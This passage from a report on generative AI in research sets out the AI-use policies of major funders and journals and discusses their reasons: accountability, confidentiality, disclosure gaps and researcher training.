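| European Commission guidelines (2025 version) | Use throughout the research process | Researchers stay responsible, name the tools they used substantially and protect confidential material | AI as an author, and substantial use in peer review or in assessing proposals |
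| *Nature* journals (from 2023) | Use in research and writing | A description of the use in the paper, except for copy-editing | AI as an author, most AI-generated images, and uploading manuscripts under review |
| *Science* journals (revised late 2023) | Use in research and writing, after an earlier ban on AI-generated text | Disclosure of the tool, its version and the prompts | AI as an author, and AI-written peer reviews |
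| US National Institutes of Health (2023 and 2025) | Limited help with preparing an application | Applications that contain the applicants' own ideas | Generative AI in peer review, and applications that AI has substantially developed |

None of these rules depends on whether models understand anything. The bans on AI authors rest on accountability, so a more accurate model would still be ineligible. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in guidance that Marelli's group quotes, says that authorship carries accountability, "which cannot be effectively applied to AI systems".

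The bans on using AI for peer review rest largely on confidentiality, since a reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a commercial chatbot shares it with a company. Schulz's group points out that a reviewer could avoid this by running an open model on her own computer. That would still not address Bender's objection that reviewers owe their colleagues their own judgement.

The National Institutes of Health gave originality and fairness as reasons for its 2025 policy, which also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026) describes a study of proposals that two large universities submitted to American funders from 2021 to 2025. In that study, scientists who used AI to draft their proposals won more money, but their ideas may have been less likely to advance their fields.

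Only the joint statement on evidence synthesis makes permission depend, even partly, on measured error. In practice, authors have to justify a tool by citing tests of its accuracy on similar work. The disclosure rules don't require this, so a paper can name the model, its version and every prompt without telling readers how often the model was wrong. Mo notes that no major journal requires authors to submit an agent's logs. A researcher could have an agent try 100 analyses, publish the most convenient one and say truthfully that AI had helped. That would break the ordinary norms against selective reporting, but readers couldn't tell it had happened.

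The rules make researchers responsible for whatever a model produces, so the rules work only if researchers can recognise its mistakes. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools in their work, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 27% thought they had adequate training.
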